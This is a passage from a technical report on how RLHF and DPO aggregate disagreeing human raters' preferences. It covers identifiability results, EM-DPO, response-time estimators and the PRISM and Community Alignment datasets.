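RLHF does worse than Nash learning even when nothing limits how far the trained model can move from the reference model. With such a limit, its distortion is exponentially worse. The limit makes the problem harder to analyze because the sizes of the rewards then matter as well as their order. RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the two answers in each pair aren't independent samples from the same source, as when developers pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's.

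These are worst cases, and they may arise only in unusual populations. Their practical importance is disputed. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply to this work subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Is average utility the right target?

Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that individuals and society all choose consistently between lotteries. If society also treats everyone alike and is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues note that their own utilities concern definite answers rather than lotteries, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

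Another possible target is the Borda count, which gives every rater's ranking the same range of scores, so nobody gains influence by caring more. Xiao and colleagues point out that a language model, unlike an election, doesn't have to settle on one winner. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, it can produce them in those proportions. Choosing a target means deciding whose preferences count and by how much. A developer who pools labels without choosing still gets a rule by default, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences" when the contractors aren't representative.

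Averaging utilities also requires a common unit. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and economists have disagreed about it ever since. Choices between answers don't provide a common unit, because they reveal only the ratio of a rater's utility to that rater's noise. Aouad and colleagues get one by assuming that every rater has the same amount of noise.

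The 70/30 example depends on this assumption. The minority's choices fit a utility of −5 with ordinary noise, but they fit a utility of −1 with a fifth of the noise equally well. If the utility is −1, the minority dislikes the answer as much as the majority likes it, but chooses more carefully. The average utility is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the positive reward from the standard fit has the right sign.

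## Telling error from disagreement

Suppose a hundred raters each compare poems A and B once, and fifty choose each. The raters might all be wavering, they might be firmly divided, or they might have no preference and choose only because the interface requires a choice. A developer would want to treat these cases differently. Wavering is noise to average out, a divided population may need two different kinds of answer, and indifference gives no reason to favor either poem.

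Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these populations, however many labels the developer collects. They score a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1, and any response that favors neither answer as 0. Each rater has an average score m for the comparison, taken over all the occasions on which someone might ask. Three numbers then describe the population:

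- μ is the average of m over raters, which measures the overall lean toward A.
- τ is the variance of m between raters, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the probability that a response favors neither answer.

If raters with no preference toss a fair coin when forced to choose, the share of choices for A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so the votes give no information about where they lie within their possible ranges.

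| Population | μ | τ | α | Choices of A | Same rater changes answer when asked again | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Divided | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Tied | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. The exact limits in the theorem are α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². When 70% of raters choose A, μ is 0.4, so α can be anything from 0 to 0.6 and τ anything from 0 to 0.84. This split could arise because 70% of raters always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, or because 40% always prefer A and the other 60% toss coins.

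The fair coin is a generous assumption. If raters break ties by habit, the votes don't even reveal μ.

### Repeated questions and an option to abstain

A developer needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain to tell the three populations in the table apart. Repeated questions separate the divided population from the other two, and the option to abstain separates the tied one.

Saravanan and colleagues derive a simple formula for repeats. Two different raters give opposite answers with probability (1 − μ²)/2. One rater who answers twice gives opposite answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, which is lower because both answers come from a person with the same m. Subtracting one from the other gives τ/2, so

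τ = 2 × (disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves).

Suppose two different raters disagree 35% of the time, and a rater asked twice gives different answers 30% of the time. The persistent component is then 2 × (0.35 − 0.30) = 0.10. It would be 0.70 if every rater always repeated their first answer, so a seventh of the disagreement is persistent. The more popular answer gets about 77% of the choices, and individual raters' chances of choosing it vary around that average with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

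The developer would need about 700 repeated judgments, and 700 pairs of judgments by different raters, to put a five-point gap two standard errors above zero. The retest and agreement rates also have to come from the same comparisons. Combining the 68% retest rate from the memory study with the 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's raters would give a negative τ, but a variance can't be negative.

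The researchers use the three numbers to choose an action. If α exceeds a threshold, the developer should ask further questions or take no side. If α is low and τ exceeds its threshold, the developer should personalize. Otherwise the developer should treat the disagreement as noise. Someone still has to choose the thresholds. When τ and α lie 0.1 away from them, guaranteeing the correct classification of a single comparison with 95% confidence takes about 61,000 single labels, 15,000 repeated judgments and 1,000 labels with an abstain option. These bounds are cautious. In simulations with 512 single labels per comparison and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds, the rule reliably recovered the right action when it had both of those kinds.

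This is a workshop paper, and its only tests use synthetic data built from its own proofs. That matters less than it would for an empirical claim, because the formula follows from the assumptions in a few lines. The bigger concern is the assumption that a rater's two answers are independent, apart from the stable preference behind them. Memory can make them dependent. If raters in the example recognize a third of the repeated pairs and give the same answer as before, their disagreement with themselves falls from 30% to 20%, and the estimate of τ triples to 0.30. A mood that lasts the whole session has a similar effect. Waiting longer gives raters time to forget, but it also gives them time to change their minds, which the formula counts as inconsistency.

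An abstain option doesn't by itself show why a rater abstained. Saravanan and colleagues put ties, refusals and answers that a rater can't compare into one category, and a rater in a hurry may also abstain to avoid reading.

### The same information without repeats

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, need only two different comparisons from each rater, so no one has to answer the same question twice. They train a model on many such pairs of labels to predict the probability that a rater chooses a given answer in both comparisons. They then give the model the same comparison twice, as if a rater had answered it again.

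Let J₁ be the predicted probability that a rater chooses A both times, and J₂ the probability of A and then B. Their sum is the overall share for A, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance between raters in the probability of choosing A. In the hypothetical example, J₁ is 0.624 and J₂ is 0.15, which gives a variance of 0.025. This equals τ/4, because a scale from −1 to +1 is twice as wide as one from 0 to 1. Memory can't distort this estimate, but the model has to extrapolate to a repeated comparison that its training data may never contain.

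Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct DPO, which otherwise treats a varied population as one rater with the average utilities. If the raters' utility gaps have mean d and variance V, the share for A is roughly

σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the earlier population where half the raters had a gap of 4 and half a gap of 0, the variance is 4, and the correction lowers the predicted share for A from 88% to 72%, close to the true 74%. It works less well when tastes are further apart. For the 70% of raters who valued an answer at +1 and the 30% who valued it at −5, the corrected prediction is 62%, compared with 31% without the correction and a true share of 51%.

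### Identifying groups of raters

A variance measures how much raters differ but doesn't show which raters agree with each other. To estimate that, a developer can fit a mixed logit with a small number of groups.

Whether pairwise comparisons contain enough information to recover the groups depends partly on how many probabilities they supply and how many unknowns there are. With two groups and n answers, the unknowns are 2(n − 1) free weights and one group share, and the pairs supply n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. Four answers give six probabilities for seven unknowns, which is too few, but five answers give ten for nine. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that five answers are enough, even if every comparison comes from a different anonymous rater. Four are enough if raters pick from sets of three or give Plackett–Luce rankings.

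The result is generic, so it holds for all combinations of weights and group shares except a set that a random draw would almost never land in. In one such exception, half the raters value each unit of rhyme at +2 and half value it at −2. Every pair of poems that differ only in rhyme then splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about rhyme. The two cases differ when raters choose among three poems with a little, a moderate amount and a lot of rhyme. Raters who don't care about rhyme pick each poem a third of the time, while the divided raters pick each of the two extremes 44% of the time and the moderate poem only 12%. The division is therefore visible in choices among three poems but not in pairwise comparisons.

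Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that the problem with pairs is general. Even with an unlimited number of users, pairs don't identify the users' hidden preferences if each user supplies limited data. Rankings of three or more answers do identify them, even if the rankings are incomplete.

The result for five answers is consistent with this because it assumes exactly two groups. If the population can contain any mixture of tastes, cases like the rhyme example are no longer rare. If we replace the indifferent raters in any population with two equal groups with exactly opposite tastes, no pair probability changes, so pairwise comparisons can't show which population supplied the data.

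A population near an exception is also hard to distinguish from a uniform one in practice. If 55% of raters value rhyme at +2 and 45% at −2, poems one unit apart in rhyme split them 53.8% to 46.2%, and poems two units apart split them 54.8% to 45.2%. A uniform population that matched the first split would give 57.6% on the second. Telling the two populations apart would take several thousand comparisons of each pair.

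All these results assume that each rater's own choices follow the Plackett–Luce rule. This assumption specifies the noise in one person's choices, so the developer can attribute any departure from the rule to differences between people. If a decoy changes how individual raters judge a set of three, the fitted model may include a second group of raters that does not exist.

### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose EM-DPO, a training method for data in which the developer knows which choices came from the same rater but not which group the rater belongs to. It is based on expectation–maximization, a standard statistical procedure that here alternates between guessing each rater's group and refitting the model.

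1. The developer chooses the number of groups, creates a copy of the language model for each, and starts from a rough guess about the groups.
2. For each rater, the algorithm multiplies each group's share of the population by the probability that the group's model gives to all of that rater's choices. Scaling these products to add up to one gives the rater's probability of belonging to each group.
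3. The algorithm trains each group's model with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting each rater's choices by their probability of belonging to that group. It also updates the group shares to the average of these probabilities.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of raters. The first group's model currently gives a concise answer an 80% chance of beating a detailed one, and the second group's model gives it a 30% chance. A rater chooses the concise answer in four comparisons out of five. Those five choices have a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082 under the first model and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.006 under the second. The rater therefore has about a 94% probability of belonging to the first group, and their choices count mostly toward fitting the first model. If the rater had made only one choice, for the concise answer, the probability would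 have been 73%, so the method needs several choices per rater to sort people with any confidence.

The result is one language model per group. For developers who want a single model, Chidambaram and colleagues add a step that combines the group models by minimizing the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much worse off it is with the shared model than with its own.

EM-DPO can give a consistent minority its own model, whereas the method of Huang and colleagues would rate the same people as unreliable. But raters who always click the longer answer to save time are also consistent, so EM-DPO may wrongly give them a model too. Shirali and colleagues object that expectation–maximization adds considerable complexity, comes without guarantees, and needs further assumptions before the groups can be identified. The procedure raises the likelihood at each full step but can stop at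 a local peak, so different starting guesses may produce different groups.

### Consistency and sample efficiency

Shirali and colleagues show that a different difficulty remains even when every rater's group is known. They assume an ideal dataset, in which the groups are equal in size and a member of each group labels every pair. They then look for a loss function that trains the language model directly on the labels, as DPO's does, and converges on the model with the highest average utility.

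One such loss uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. Under Bradley–Terry, a group's odds of choosing A over B are exp(its utility for A minus its utility for B). The odds that all groups choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of the groups' odds, which is exp(the sum of their utility gaps). The logarithm of this product, divided by the number of groups, is exactly the average gap.

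In the earlier 70/30 example with ten groups, seven value the answer at +1 and three at −5, and the ordinary fit gets the sign of the average wrong. With only unanimous labels, rejections outnumber acceptances by a factor of exp(8), or about 3,000, and the estimate is −8/10 = −0.8, which is the correct average. But all ten groups agree only about once in 10,000 labelings, and the method discards the rest.

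The researchers prove that this waste is unavoidable for any consistent loss that depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give them. With more than three groups whose choices follow Bradley–Terry, such a loss has to ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. A developer therefore can't combine consistency, use of all the labels and direct training of the language model on those labels. The variance correction uses all the labels but isn't consistent. Fitting a separate reward model for each group, averaging the rewards and relabeling the data with the average doesn't train the language model directly on the original labels, and it requires training and storing a model for every group.

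Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-label loss on Llama-3-8B, using prompts and answers from HH-RLHF. Three simulated groups supplied the labels, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium. Ordinary DPO ordered 67.4% of test pairs as the average reward did, and the unanimous-label version ordered 71.7% that way. For reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. However, the researchers obtained a unanimous label for every pair by drawing new simulated choices until the three groups agreed. No developer could keep asking real raters until they agreed, so the comparison shows the benefit of a consistent loss but not how many extra labels it would require.

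### Response times as a measure of strength

A rater's response time may carry some of the missing information, even if the rater's identity wasn't recorded. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence for A or B accumulates as a random walk that starts at zero and drifts toward the better option at a speed v, equal to the difference in utility between the two. The rater chooses A if the walk reaches a boundary at b first, or B if it reaches −b first, and the response time is how long this takes.

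The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The times help measure the strength of a preference because a strong preference reaches the boundary sooner. The table uses a boundary of 1 and measures time relative to the average for a rater with no preference.

| Bradley–Terry gap (2bv) | Chooses the preferred answer | Average response time |
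|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 0.04 |

A rater whose utilities for two options differ by 5 makes almost the same choices as one whose utilities differ by 50, but the second rater decides about ten times as fast. Similarly, when raters split evenly on a comparison, slow responses suggest that they are indifferent, and fast responses suggest that they form two groups with opposite preferences.

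The estimator gives each choice a signed weight, positive for A and negative for B. Quick choices get large weights, roughly b/t for a very short response time t, and slow choices get weights close to zero. Echenique and colleagues prove that if b is known, the expected value of these signed weights equals the average drift, whatever the mixture of tastes. Since b is usually unknown, they estimate it from the fastest responses, whose frequency depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. The combined estimator is consistent even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice. When utilities are weighted sums of features, regressing the signed weights on the feature differences recovers the average utility weights.

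The main assumption is that all raters have the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. This provides the common unit that choices alone lack. A rater with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 2.5 has the same choice probabilities as one with a boundary of 5 and a drift of 0.5, but the second, more cautious rater takes 25 times as long on average. An analyst with many timed choices from each rater could tell strong feeling from careful judgment. The pooled estimator assumes that raters don't differ in caution, and its inventors name different boundaries as a subject for further work. The proofs also assume that utility differences have an upper limit, but an appendix relaxes this assumption.

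Carelessness is a more serious problem for the kind of data this report covers, where raters are paid by the batch. A rater who clicks without reading responds very quickly, so the method treats the click as an intense preference. With b = 1, a response that takes a twentieth of the indifferent rater's average time gets a weight of about 19. Random clicks cancel out on average, but they add a lot of noise and distort the estimate of the boundary, which relies on the fastest responses. Long answers cause the opposite error, because raters spend most of their time reading them and the basic model doesn't account for reading time, although Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment.

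The tests of the method used simulated data and real choices between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. In the simulations, the method's error kept shrinking as data accumulated, while the error of the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit leveled off. The real dataset has 13,793 choices by 98 people. With 5,000 of those choices, the method's estimate of the direction of the average preference was about 4° from the target, compared with 6° to 7° for Bradley–Terry. The improvement is small, and the target was an average of Bradley–Terry fits to each person's choices. Neither test involved judgments of a language model's answers. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, though adding a timer to the interface would be easy.

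### What PRISM and Community Alignment contain

Most of these methods require a record of which labels came from the same person, and some require several people to judge the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset that meets both requirements. Its raters come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and each picks the best of four answers. The researchers compare it with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and with PRISM, whose raters scored replies from 21 language models.

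| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels separated by rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

With ten raters on a prompt, a developer can measure disagreement between people directly, but only roughly. When seven of ten prefer one answer to another, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 35% to 93%. Sorting raters into groups is more practical with a median of 26 conversations per rater than with PRISM's median of six. But the researchers don't list repeated judgments by the same rater among the design features, and without them the formula for τ has only one of its two inputs. Raters explained their choice in 44% of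 comparisons, and these explanations may show in individual cases whether someone misread an answer or wanted something different from it.

### Similar answers conceal disagreement

Even perfect records of who chose what can't show a disagreement that the displayed answers give raters no chance to express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every displayed answer is secular, both groups would choose on other grounds, such as warmth or length. The τ calculated from these choices could be near zero, which would correctly describe the choices between those answers but not reflect the division between the raters.

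To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared contrasting answers, most of which varied along two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasize physical and economic security, to self-expression. People's choices were spread widely over both scales in every country. English answers from 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, where they matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

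Sampling several answers from one model does little to fix this. In sets of four answers, the models produced at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. A higher temperature didn't reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values.

The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither. For the first prompt of each conversation in Community Alignment, raters saw three answers from this procedure and one ordinary answer from a Llama model. Fewer near-duplicates should also reduce the vote-splitting that distorts choices from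 larger sets.

They then tested whether language models could learn each of the four values from preference data. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, beat their original versions only slightly more often than chance. Those fine-tuned on negatively correlated samples from a single model won around 70% to 90% of the time. A GPT-4o judge supplied all the training labels and scored the results. It consistently chose whichever answer better fitted one value, so the experiment shows that a preference becomes learnable once the answers differ along the right dimension, but not that a developer can separate several preferences in the choices of a mixed group of people.

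Answers designed to divide people will produce more disagreement than users would have about a chatbot's ordinary answers, so the rate of disagreement in such a dataset can't be used to estimate disagreement in everyday use. The model that writes the answers also determines which differences appear. If it contrasts religious with secular condolences but always writes four paragraphs, raters can't show that they wanted one sentence.

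### Personalized rewards

A developer with enough labels from each rater can give each person their own reward function instead of assigning people to groups. Sixty-seven comparisons are too few to train a separate reward model from scratch, but the developer can learn a few reward functions from everyone's data and estimate only each person's weight on each one. If the only thing to estimate is a rater's tendency to choose concise answers, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 67 comparisons, compared with 11 for the 19 comparisons of PRISM's median rater.

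The developer can use these rewards to adapt answers to each user, or average them to train one model for everybody, which Shirali and colleagues suggest as the practical way around their theorem. They note that a single model may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

A personalized reward also captures stable bad habits, such as always picking the longest answer to save time. Asking the rater the same questions again wouldn't expose the habit, because they would pick the longest answer again.
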